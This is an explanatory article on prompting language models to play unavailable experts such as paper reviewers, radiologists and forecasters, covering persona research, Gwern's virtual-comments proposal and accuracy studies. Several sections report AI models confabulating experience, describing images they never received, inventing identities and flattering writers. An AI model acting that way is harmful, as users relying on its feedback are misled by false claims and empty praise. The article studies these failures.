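# Simulating unavailable experts with language models: feedback in place of scarce reviewers and professionals

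## How a language model is made to play an expert

A simulated expert is a language model that a user has instructed to answer as an expert would. People use simulated experts mostly when real ones are unavailable, such as when an author wants a referee's comments before submitting a paper or a patient wants a radiologist's reading of a scan. Some people value the practice because it provides feedback that users would not otherwise get. Others think the expert role is unnecessary, since the user could put the same question to the model directly. Still others object to the borrowed names and credentials, which can make advice seem authoritative when no expert is accountable for it.

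A typical case is a doctoral student who has finished a draft and has no one to read it. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students worldwide, and about half reported spending less than an hour a week with their supervisors. A student without a reader can paste the draft into a chatbot and ask it to respond as three reviewers. *Reviewers Panel*, an online prompting guide, has a prompt for this, meant for papers on human-computer interaction. The London School of Economics (LSE) published a longer prompt with four reviewers, written for GPT-4o and the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which were current in 2024.

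The LSE panel consisted of a methodologist, a theorist, a judge of practical impact and a critic of the writing, all of them "highly critical". Each had to name at least two strengths and at least five weaknesses, and link every weakness to a quotation or passage so that the student could check it. The panel therefore had to make at least twenty criticisms, however good the draft, and LSE accepted that many might be irrelevant. It still recommended harsh reviewers because generic requests for feedback tend to produce generic, flattering answers.

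### Prediction and the pull of the assistant

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which the model continues with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are likely to follow in the large body of public text used to train it.

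The vertical bar in the formula means "given", and everything to its right is a condition on the prediction. An instruction to answer as a methodologist becomes part of that condition. It makes the words methodologists write in reviews, such as those about sampling or confounding variables, more probable and the words of a friendly chat less probable. Ordinary chatbots work the same way. In Shanahan's simplified version, a hidden preamble introduces a conversation between a user and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the model writes what such an agent would plausibly say.

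*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model that predicts its training text well must in some form represent the people who wrote most of it, including their aims and habits of thought. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama, for instance, requires a working model of him. On this view, an expert prompt selects from the many characters the model learned in training.

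The prompt leaves open a distribution of possible characters, which the conversation narrows. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the model to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the ones before. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object. Similarly, the student's "Reviewer 1" is one draw from many possible methodologists, and running the same prompt again may produce another with different objections.

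So far this describes a model fresh from its training on text. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people find helpful and harmless, and Marks and colleagues interpret this later stage as the refinement of one particular character, the Assistant. An expert role therefore has to compete with a strong default. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, write the competition as a product:

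π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

Here a is a possible action or answer, c is the persona, and h is everything that has happened so far. The factor q measures how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w measures how readily the model produces it regardless of the persona. If either factor is close to zero, the action is unlikely. For example, if the persona is a referee who would tell the student to abandon the project, q may be high for that advice, but the model may still not give it because w is small.

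To see how much each factor contributes, Zhang and colleagues had six models play the characters of 40 stories and compared their choices with and without the persona at 3,846 decision points. About three times in four, the model's default choice was already one the persona would accept. The persona changed how hard the character pushed in fewer than one choice in five, and in one in six the model held back by default where the persona would have pressed. The characters were fictional, so the rates may not carry over to manuscript reviews, but the tendency to hold back is consistent with LSE's complaint about flattery. Similarly, *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-4o and most other tuned models were less faithful to personas that people tend to dislike, such as careless or closed-minded ones.

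Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default inside the models. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity during each. The activity varied most along a line from roles such as ghost and bard to the Assistant, with the reviewer, evaluator and consultant close to the Assistant. A chatbot should therefore be able to play a reviewer easily. But the role may also change the model's answer only slightly from what it would have written without it, which is one reason to test whether expert prompts improve accuracy at all.

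The three models also kept their own identity when given professional roles. A model told to be a lawyer would typically introduce itself as a language model that could help with legal questions. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed the models' internal activity away from the Assistant, Qwen said as an economist that it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it claimed to be Alex Carter, with more than ten years of experience. Fluent but invented claims like these are called confabulations, and they became more common as the models played their roles more completely.

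Long conversations weaken the role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues of over 100 rounds with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the personas gradually faded back towards the default. They faded faster when the user brought tasks to complete, as a student with a draft does. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within as few as eight rounds and suggests that sycophancy may add to it. If a student disputes every point with the harsh reviewer, the model could well revert to the default Assistant.

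### From a job title to a digital twin

Methods of simulating an expert differ mainly in how much information they use about a real person. A role persona uses none and only instructs the model to answer as a kind of expert. This is still standard advice. A University of Oxford (2025) handout on prompting, for example, suggests roles such as "systematic reviewer" or "clinician". The model bases its answers on whatever people of that kind have written in public.

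A named persona is an instruction to answer as a particular real person. It adds only the information that the training text contained by and about that person, which may be a great deal for a prolific essayist and almost nothing for the average professor. With so little information, the model will probably answer as a generic professor under a specific name, and the user cannot reliably tell this from the answer alone.

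The user can narrow this gap by supplying the person's writings. In *DeepConnect*, Feng, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a system for researchers who want to approach a possible collaborator in another field. It draws on a public catalogue of scholarly papers and lets the user rehearse the conversation with a simulation based on the collaborator's publications before writing to the real person. In a study with 12 researchers, the system raised their confidence about talking across disciplines. Confidence is a reasonable aim for a rehearsal, but it does not show whether the real collaborator would have answered as the simulation did.

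A developer can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on text by the person or group it will play. The change is then stored in the model's parameters and does not depend on an instruction at the top of a long conversation. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces this approach to Character-LLM, a system from 2023. Fine-tuning does seem to keep the model in its role better than prompting alone. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in civic meetings and measured how accurately their turns could be traced to the right speaker early and late in the simulation. The average change in accuracy between early and late turns fell from 0.128 with prompting alone to 0.080 after fine-tuning, although only 12 of 18 comparisons improved.

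A digital twin is a model given data about one real person, such as interviews, survey answers or writings, so that it answers as that person would. *TwinVoice* (2025) traces the term to engineering, where it meant a virtual counterpart of a physical system, and criticises much of the work on human twins for only imitating style. The most thorough attempt to go beyond style is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model and had it predict each person's answers to survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. A later version of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

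| What the model had about each person | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A short self-description, which resembles what many users write when they set up a persona, did hardly better than ignoring the individual altogether. Fine-tuning and interviews can also be combined. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' interviews and answers. These results concern the attitudes of the general public, and predicting what a particular cardiologist would say about a particular patient is a different task.

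Any of these constructions can be extended to a simulated panel, in which the user pools answers from several simulated experts as if they came from a group of people. Usually a single model plays every member, as in the LSE prompt. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that personas on one model tend either to lose their individuality or to turn into caricatures. In every model that followed its trait descriptions closely, personas "high" and "low" in a trait were more than six standard deviations apart, a distance at which two human groups would not overlap. Some of the caricature in the LSE panel comes from the prompt itself, which describes one reviewer as "obsessed" with method and another as "fixated" on theory. The panel's four reviewers are also not independent, so the student learns less when all of them find the same fault than when four people do.

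### What the user still has to supply

On another page, LSE advises researchers to treat the model like a new colleague on the first day and explain the background and local jargon. This comparison suits unpublished opinions, such as a supervisor's private doubts about a data set or a committee member's remark from last spring, because they aren't in any training text. Even a two-hour interview misses whatever the interviewer didn't think to ask about.

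Tacit skill is harder to pass on to a model because experts may be unable to put it into words. Most of the professionals in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) were confident that a model could not replicate the full scope of their work, citing its ethical and relational side. They were judging a possible replacement for themselves, so their confidence is better evidence of what the work involves than of what models can do.

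A model playing a radiologist may give an opinion on a scan it has not received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that are common in such tests, most did so in 90 to 100% of cases. When Gemini 3 Pro imagined scans and skin photographs, its diagnoses leaned towards disease, and melanoma was among the frequent ones. If an upload fails, a model can therefore still produce a complete and alarming report.

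Good experts also stay within the limits of their knowledge. *CHARM* (2026) points out that the boundary that matters for a simulated expert is what the character knows, which may be much less than what the model has learned. A heart specialist would send a patient with a rash to someone else, but a model playing the specialist was also trained on dermatology textbooks. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested such boundaries with game characters who, for example, overhear a secret in a language they do not speak. Eleven open-weight models used the secret 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Five of six closed models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely did so when the input stated the limit, though changes in its format made two of the six use the secret again.

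The remedy that worked consistently was to leave the secret out of the input. A user cannot do this with a simulated heart specialist, because the knowledge a real specialist would lack is in the model's parameters. The user can only describe the limits of the specialist's knowledge in the prompt, which requires knowing those limits first.

### Four standards of success

Arguments about whether simulated experts "work" often confuse four standards, each of which needs its own comparison. The simplest is that readers cannot tell the simulation from the real person, which researchers can test by showing them both without labels. The second, group match, is agreement between the average or spread of simulated answers and that of a real group of experts, so testing it requires a sample of experts. The third, individual match, is success in predicting how one real person's answers differ from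 those of colleagues. Testing it requires that person's own answers, preferably given twice, because people contradict themselves and a fair score (normalised accuracy) divides the simulation's accuracy by that person's consistency. The fourth is usefulness to the person who asked, which means that the draft or decision turns out better than it would have without the feedback.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, based on Qwen 2.5, on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the average radiologist by more than 10% using only patterns in the wording, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. This is an extreme case of passing one standard and failing another, because the model would be useless to a patient with an actual X-ray.

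The same distinctions apply to ordinary feedback. Suppose the student's chatbot, playing the supervisor, objects in her dry manner that the sample is too small. Labmates think the comment is genuine, and three outside referees would have raised the same objection, so it also matches the group's view. But the real supervisor thinks the sample is fine and the research question is wrong, so the simulation has missed the one opinion peculiar to her. The objection is also no use to the student, who cannot enlarge the sample because data collection ended a year ago. The chatbot then points out that two columns in a table have swapped headings. Only this second comment improves the thesis, though no referee would have bothered to make it and the supervisor would not have noticed the error.

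## The case for simulated feedback when no expert can be reached

People who defend simulated experts usually compare them with having no feedback at all. *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* (Benharrak, Zindulka et al., 2024) gives three examples from its study of a writing tool. One writer wanted comments from a professor who had once taught her and might since have moved to another university. Another wanted to hear from a radiologist, and radiologists are scarce and expensive. A third wanted "the mean reviewer" while still working on the paper, long before a conference would assign one.

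Simulated feedback can help a writer who cannot reach an expert, even if it differs from what the expert would have said. If a simulated methodologist complains that a draft never explains how the researchers found their participants, the author can check the draft and add the missing explanation, whether or not a real methodologist would have noticed the gap. The case for simulation is stronger when such complaints overlap more with those of real reviewers, but it does not depend on the overlap. It is weaker when the author cannot check a complaint. A student whose choice of statistical test is criticized, for example, may need an expert to tell her whether the objection is right.

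The comparison also applies only when the author has no other reader. A student who asks a chatbot instead of a labmate gains only if the chatbot's feedback is better than the labmate's would have been.

### Virtual comments on a forum draft

In *Virtual Comments*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a detailed proposal for simulated feedback on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on rationality and AI. The proposal, dated 29 November 2024 in his index of *Blog Posts*, grew out of a conversation that August with Rafe Kennedy and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site. Gwern mainly argues that if a language model can predict an obvious criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, the author may as well address it before publishing. He adds that the real Yudkowsky is unlikely to comment anyway.

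To build the system, Gwern would first fine-tune a model on every article and comment in the forum's archive, along with details such as the commenter's name, the date and the karma, the score members give a comment by voting. If fine-tuning proved impractical, the archive could go into the prompt instead. Prompt caching, then a new feature, makes this affordable because the software processes the long text once and reuses the stored result for every later request. Gwern estimated that processing millions of tokens would take up to a minute and cost up to a dollar.

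The author's own posts and comments would go in next, followed by the draft. The model would then write a comment as each of several known members, and could add the replies that others would probably make. After each comment, it would predict the karma. Because the score comes after the comment, the software can discard comments with low predictions. This wastes some computation, which Gwern thought was better than wasting the author's time.

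The author would see the remaining comments attached to the draft like ordinary forum comments, and could ask for particular kinds. Although the scheme simulates famous critics, Gwern ranked these kinds by likely usefulness with typos first, then style, confusing passages, terminology and related work, and only then criticism. The author could also vote comments down, and the low scores would go back into the training data.

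The virtual comments would disappear when the author published the post. An author who liked one could copy it into the text and would then be responsible for any mistake in it. If the site kept some comments visible, Gwern wanted them collapsed at the bottom of the page with a label in front of the username, so that neither readers nor future models would attribute them to the real person.

A member who replied to the forum version, in *gwern's Shortform*, saw a large benefit for newcomers. They spent a fair amount of time writing comments that experienced users would find obvious, such as explaining old arguments or telling enthusiastic beginners why everyone was downvoting them. Simulated comments could give beginners the same information before they post. The case for simulated feedback over none is probably strongest for newcomers, since they have few contacts on the forum and make the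 most predictable mistakes.

### Named critics and suitable groups

In 2024 Gwern wanted chatbots to simulate named people when criticising essays, because he considered generic requests for criticism hardly worthwhile. The answers tended to be flattering or obvious, which he blamed on "mode collapse", a narrowing in which a tuned model falls back on a few typical ways of answering. Invented characters with names like "Skeptic" had helped somewhat. He argued that real names should work better because almost all models are trained on text from LessWrong and have learned a lot about its prominent writers, so naming one would elicit actual arguments and more disagreement. Fine-tuning on the forum's archive would add knowledge of its subjects and further reduce the chatbot's tendency to avoid judgement. He still suspected that a simulation of him would be milder than he is.

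This expectation fits the evidence that models drift back to the default Assistant, but Gwern did not test named critics against a generic prompt. LessWrong is also a favourable case because its best-known members have argued in public for years.

Generic feedback has also improved since then. In a comment on a month-long blogging event in late 2025, Gwern wrote that models were already good at giving feedback on essays, asking questions and suggesting parts to expand. Another forum member was using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from that year, to look for flaws in posts, objections to pre-empt and likely responses. Virtual comments were supposed to provide much of this, and the member mentioned no named critics. Gwern asked whether this still worked, given how sycophantic later versions of the model had become.

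Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave simpler advice in a post that Blockchain News' *Understanding LLMs as Simulators* dates to 7 December 2025. He recommended thinking of language models as simulators. Instead of asking a model what it thinks about a topic, he suggested asking, "What would be a good group of people to explore xyz?", and then what those people would say. In his view, a model has not formed opinions by thinking about the topic over time, as a person does, and when a user addresses it as "you", it simulates a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data. A plain question therefore also gets a simulated answer, from a character the user did not choose.

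Karpathy's advice suits people who do not know which experts they need. A patient with an unexplained symptom may not know that a rheumatologist would be relevant, and the model can suggest one. The method needs no archive or fine-tuning, but it leaves out the filter that Gwern considered essential, so the user has to read everything. The simulated experts have not thought about the topic themselves, so the method can help only to the extent that real people like them have, and have written down their conclusions. Karpathy offered it as a way to explore a topic and made no claim about how accurate the answers would be.

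A tool for academic authors can also choose the reviewers for the user. The one in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, selects them from a large pool of reviewer personas. Each persona is meant to give a balanced review, unlike the LSE reviewers, which each concentrated on a single aspect.

### What writers did with GPT-3.5 personas

Benharrak and colleagues built a text editor called Impressona and watched people use it. It ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so the studies are now of historical interest. The writer described a persona in a sidebar, selected a passage and clicked on the persona's name to get its comments. Five people tried a first version, with a single text box for describing one persona. Eleven others tried a second version, which suggested attributes in a form, allowed several personas and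 saved past feedback.

Each session lasted an hour, including 35 minutes in which participants wrote while thinking aloud. Interviews and questionnaires followed. Most participants were young academics, whom the researchers recruited through their networks, and 11 of the 16 brought a real writing project, such as a research paper or a grant proposal.

Many of the personas were experts, such as a history professor, a PhD adviser or a hardware specialist to check that an article was correct. Others came from the publication process, such as reviewers and editors. Some participants based personas on real people, partly because inventing one was hard. Describing the first persona took almost four minutes on average, and participants who chose a real person could enter that person's background and research interests. Four participants wanted strict or critical readers. Benharrak (2024), in a summary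 also titled *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation*, adds that writers varied how close the persona was to them, from a PhD colleague to a New York Times journalist.

All 16 participants called the feedback helpful, and 12 changed their texts in response. They most valued seeing the draft from several points of view, which 11 said was difficult without the personas. One liked getting feedback from different kinds of people "without actually having to find them". Some revised a paragraph and then asked the same persona whether it had improved. They took a better second review as a sign of progress, although the model might have given a different review even if the paragraph had not changed.

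The participants also found the comments long, repetitive and unspecific. One complained of having to read each time who the persona was. The researchers' prompt had partly caused this, because its examples opened with phrases such as "As a history professor". The flattery was harder to explain. The researchers counted 63 instances of praise across 68 pieces of feedback. One participant asked for a mean reviewer but got polite comments, which included a remark that the reviewer's mean attitude might affect the credibility of the feedback.

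These results are good evidence that writers liked the idea, but weaker evidence for everything else. No comparison group wrote without feedback or with a plain chatbot, and no one rated the texts before and after the feedback. One participant believed that the real person behind a persona would have answered much the same, but nobody asked that person. Another felt "pressured to actually make the changes" because the persona was supposed to be the expert. A writer who follows bad advice out of deference can end up with a worse draft than one who got no feedback.

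Benharrak and colleagues also suggested that readers could define their own personas and say what the simulation should look for. A professor with no time to review individual drafts could then at least decide what her simulated version criticizes.

### Why simulated critics invent experience

In early 2025, *When will LLMs become human-level bloggers?* asked why even people who expected very capable AI soon did not want to read posts or comments by language models. One reader replied that models had nothing to say, because a worthwhile post begins with someone learning something new about the world. A virtual comment that only points out a gap in an argument doesn't need this. The lack of new knowledge becomes a problem when the system prompts the model for comments that forum members would rate highly, since members tend to reward new evidence.

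Gwern raised an objection to his own proposal after Habryka showed him what an untuned model wrote when asked for high-karma comments. Highly rated comments on LessWrong often cite studies or personal experience, so if an author posts that some method X might be helpful, the simulated Gwern may reply that he has tried X over a hundred times and it never worked. Such a comment would be very valuable from the real Gwern, but the model has made it up, which is especially clear if X is too new for anyone to have tried.

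Bayes' rule shows where the invention comes from. Let d be the draft, c a possible comment and s a high score:

P(c | s, d) ∝ P(s | c, d) × P(c | d)

When a prompt asks for a comment with a high score, the probability of a given comment depends on how likely someone is to write it about this draft and how likely members are to rate it highly. The second probability is large for a comment that reports a hundred trials. The model estimates both from text, without access to what the real person has done. Asking for a high score therefore makes reports of experience more likely, but it doesn't make the experience more likely to have happened.

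Gwern calls this an "EDT-like problem", after evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would most like to learn one had performed. In the archive, a report of a hundred trials is decent evidence that someone ran them. But a model that writes such a report because these reports are associated with high scores has not run any trials. Generating text word by word adds to the problem. Once the model has written "I've tried", it has to continue the sentence as someone who has tried, and a specific, confident ending is likely.

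Scoring comments after the model has written them, as in Gwern's original plan, does not help much. Keeping only the comments with high predicted scores selects roughly the same comments as asking for high scores at the start, and a comment citing an invented trial would easily pass the filter.

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* argues that a simulation of an honest person may not be honest. Its example is an early version of ChatGPT, which reviewed nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters such as Spock. None of the characters admitted to not having heard of the films. On the internet, people rarely reply to a question about a film they have not seen, and few people ask about films that do not exist, so the training text contains many answers and few admissions of ignorance. The model predicts what a reply usually looks like, and a truthful character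 changes the style of the reply more than its accuracy.

Some readers defended the simulator view by arguing that the model could be simulating Spock in a world where the film is real, and that asking for his review implies he watched it. This is a fair reading of the film prompts, but it does not help an author decide whether to publish. If a simulated Gwern says he ran a hundred trials, that may be true in the simulated world, but the author can't rely on those trials because the real Gwern did not run them.

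Gwern considered several remedies without settling on one. The system could ask for comments at random scores instead of high ones. LessWrong members vote separately on karma and agreement, so the system could also write several comments at each combination of the two, then show the author the whole grid or have the model pick the best. Another suggestion in the forum thread was to ask only for high agreement, since a statement that many people agree with is more likely to be an opinion than a report of new evidence. The most direct solution would be to restrict comments to reasoning, general knowledge and things the person has already published, but Gwern saw no obvious way to do this.

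He also turned down a proposal to let the imitated members, or the authors receiving the comments, correct the model's mistakes. It would take too much work for too little benefit, and letting people edit comments under other people's names could create a security problem.

Using a tuned chatbot is not an easy solution. Gwern thought chatbots were much better grounded in fact than untuned models, which matches the confabulation Lu and colleagues saw when they pushed models away from the Assistant. But chatbots also had the blandness that Gwern introduced named critics to avoid.

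Deleting the comments at publication protects the forum's readers but not the author. An author who believes a simulated critic's claim about a hundred failed trials may drop a good idea, and no reader will see the comment that caused it. Authors are probably safest ignoring any experience a simulated critic reports and keeping only what they can check, such as a gap in the argument or a citation that turns out to exist.

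LessWrong's developers built a trial version of virtual comments, in which moderators had to guess which comment came from a real member with high karma. They never released it. One developer later recalled that some of the comments were interesting but none were great. In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced a more general tool that lets authors give an AI agent access to a draft, where it can leave comments and suggest edits. Claude Opus 4.6 demonstrated the feature under its own name.

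## The case for asking the model without an expert role

There is a case for getting most feedback from a model without giving it an expert role. An instruction such as "you are a cardiologist" adds no medical knowledge to what is already in the model's parameters, so it can only change how much of that knowledge the model uses and how it words the answer. Lu and colleagues found that roles such as reviewer are close to the default Assistant, so adding one should make little difference to the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

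Where the model judges better than experts do, a user who wants the correct answer would do better to ask the model without an expert role, because a faithful simulation reproduces an expert's mistakes along with the insights. This argument only holds for questions that have a correct answer. A student who wants to know what her supervisor will object to needs the supervisor's opinion, even if it is mistaken.

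### Expert roles and correct answers

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested whether expert roles help on questions with known answers. In their view a model should be competent by default, so they required only that an expert role do no harm. They measured its advantage as

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

where M is the accuracy on task T, p is the persona and ∅ means no persona. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on subjects such as law, history, algebra and logic puzzles. The nine open-weight models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, all date from 2024.

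The researchers wrote some of the roles by hand, one for each task, such as "expert in biology". They used a model, Gemma-2-27B-it, to generate the others to suit each question, at one of three levels of specialization. For a question about Minoan Crete, the broad role might be an expert in history, the focused role an expert in ancient history, and the niche role an expert in Minoan civilization.

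Expert roles raised accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Llama 3.1 70B did best with focused experts, which improved 37% of tasks and harmed none. Niche experts made Gemma 2 27B worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many. Across all models, focused and niche experts brought significant gains, but broad and handwritten ones did not, and each step in specialisation added only 0.8 percentage points. Most users probably write roles like the broad ones. The narrower roles may also have worked partly as hints, since a model chose them after reading the question. For example, "expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the concept the answering model should use.

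In most tasks, models scored about the same whether they were given the role of an expert in the matching field, a neighbouring field or an unrelated field. If a role gave the model access to more knowledge, the matching expert should have scored clearly higher.

Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Depending on the model, the worst name or colour changed accuracy significantly in 14 to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. Names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, though by less than in these worst cases. Larger models were no more robust. A user who gives a simulated reviewer a name and a biography therefore risks worse answers for no gain in expertise. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes helped, as did having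 it answer without a role first and then revise the answer in the role, but both precautions worked only in the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

In other tests, the average effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. Without a role, Mistral correctly answered that the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35/36, but it miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This would also explain why expert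 roles improved results in writing and extracting information, where a judging model rewarded format and tone.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of roles, with gains of up to 44 points. They tested 20 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 from April 2025, with eight roles such as mathematician, physician and polymath. In a second version, each model named its own role for the task. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

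| Model and test | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role from the list | Role the model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, algebra problems | 80.3 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1, school arithmetic | 86.8 | 87.0 | 85.8 | same role |
| GPT-4.1, common-sense questions | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 93.0 |
| Phi-4 14B, common-sense questions | 73.2 | 64.6 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, algebra problems | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 | 58.7 |

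The largest gain, in the last row, probably doesn't reflect better mathematics. The algebra problems have five options, so Gemma's 20.9% without a role is about what guessing would produce. Yet it solved 86% of the school arithmetic problems without a role. The scoring software took the first thing in each response that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. The role prompt may have led Gemma to state its choice in a form the software could read.

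The listed role also had an advantage with GPT-4.1, because Khan and colleagues chose the one that had worked best when they tried all eight on GPT-4o-mini. A user with a new question has no such results and has to guess which role will help. The last column is closer to that situation. On algebra, GPT-4.1 lost almost 12 points with the role it named for itself.

Expert roles can thus raise or lower accuracy, and the user can rarely tell in advance which. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. The tests also used questions with an answer key, which a draft does not have.

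### Economists with and without biographies

Forecasts are closer to the judgements people want from experts, because nobody knows the answer at the time. The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999 about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey, from 2013 to 2025, as 2,368 economists. They took the economists' descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million personas, and kept only neutral ones with expertise in European monetary policy. Each prompt also contained the ECB's latest press release and current economic figures.

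The control was the same prompt, run 100 times per round with the description removed. Average error with and without the description differed by 0.01 percentage points, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.31). GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel, and their average errors were identical in seven of 16 comparisons in the rounds up to 2023. GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of those rounds. It remained competitive in the six later rounds, but these are too few to settle whether that exposure explains its accuracy.

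The 2,368 simulated economists also gave nearly the same forecasts as one another. For inflation in the current year, the typical standard deviation was 0.164 percentage points among the human forecasters and 0.030 among the personas. For long-term unemployment, the figures were 0.582 and 0.024.

Iadisernia and Camassa note the opposite result in an earlier study of the equivalent American survey, where replacing detailed personas with a generic forecaster made the forecasts less accurate. Those personas described the education, employers and positions of the survey's actual participants. The PersonaHub descriptions mostly list research interests, and an interest in the euro area's business cycle does not imply any particular view of next year's inflation.

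A biography that implies a view can change the forecast considerably. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) studied why almost all forecasters missed the American inflation of 2021, which averaged 6.93%. For part of the study, Stevanović gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the data available in January, April, July and October of that year. Each model forecast five times under each of three conditions: as an economist active since the early 1970s, as one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and with no biography.

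With the January data, the senior economist predicted average inflation of 3.87% for the year, and the junior economist predicted 2.42%. The gap widened from 1.45 to 1.70 points in April and narrowed to 0.38 in October. Forecasts made without a biography always fell between the two.

Stevanović explains this with a theory in which people learn about inflation mainly from what they have lived through. The senior economist remembers the oil shocks of the 1970s and expects high inflation to last. The junior one has known only low inflation and expects a quick return to it. In the theory, the weight of each new observation is

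γ = θ / (t − s)

where t is the present, s is the start of the career and θ is a constant. A 16-year career thus gives new data about three times the weight that a 50-year career does. The junior economist should therefore revise faster, which would explain why the gap closed.

The gap narrowed mostly simply because, by October, both economists had the actual figures for nine months of the year they were forecasting. For the remaining three months, the senior one predicted 5.9, 5.5 and 5.2%, and the junior one 4.6, 3.9 and 3.5%. These predictions differed by about 1.5 points on average, as much as in January.

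This matters because Stevanović also uses the closing gap to answer the objection that both models were trained on text about 2021. If that training raises both forecasts equally, its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But the senior economist's biography mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, which commentators on 2021 often mentioned too, so it may have led the model to draw more on that text. The forecasts made without a biography fall in the middle, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since two biographies that push forecasts in opposite directions would produce the same order.

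The biographies changed how the models interpreted the same data. The senior economist took the 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the junior one dismissed it because money growth had not predicted inflation after 2008. Information about both precedents was available to the model in either role, and the biography influenced which one it applied. The senior economist came closer to the truth because 2021 turned out to resemble the 1970s, but a user choosing between the two in January could not have known that it would.

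### What a role makes the model look at

Defenders of expert roles can accept most of this and still argue that a role is useful because it changes what the feedback focuses on. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on a five-point scale without being told which ones used a role. A simple role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" left accuracy unchanged at about 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. More elaborate roles, which a second model matched to the question, raised depth and lowered clarity further.

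The elaborate roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Answers in these roles were longer, with more caveats and technical terms. Models used as judges tend to give long answers higher scores, so some of the added depth may be only apparent. A patient might prefer the clearer answer written without a role.

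Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, found a much larger effect on priorities. They simulated 800 reviewers for a clinical trial, 200 each of pharmacists, molecular specialists, research coordinators and clinical investigators. All reviewed the same fictional patient, whom an AI assistant had wrongly marked as eligible. A genetic test result was still pending, and the patient was taking a drug the trial excluded. The reviewers said what they would check first.

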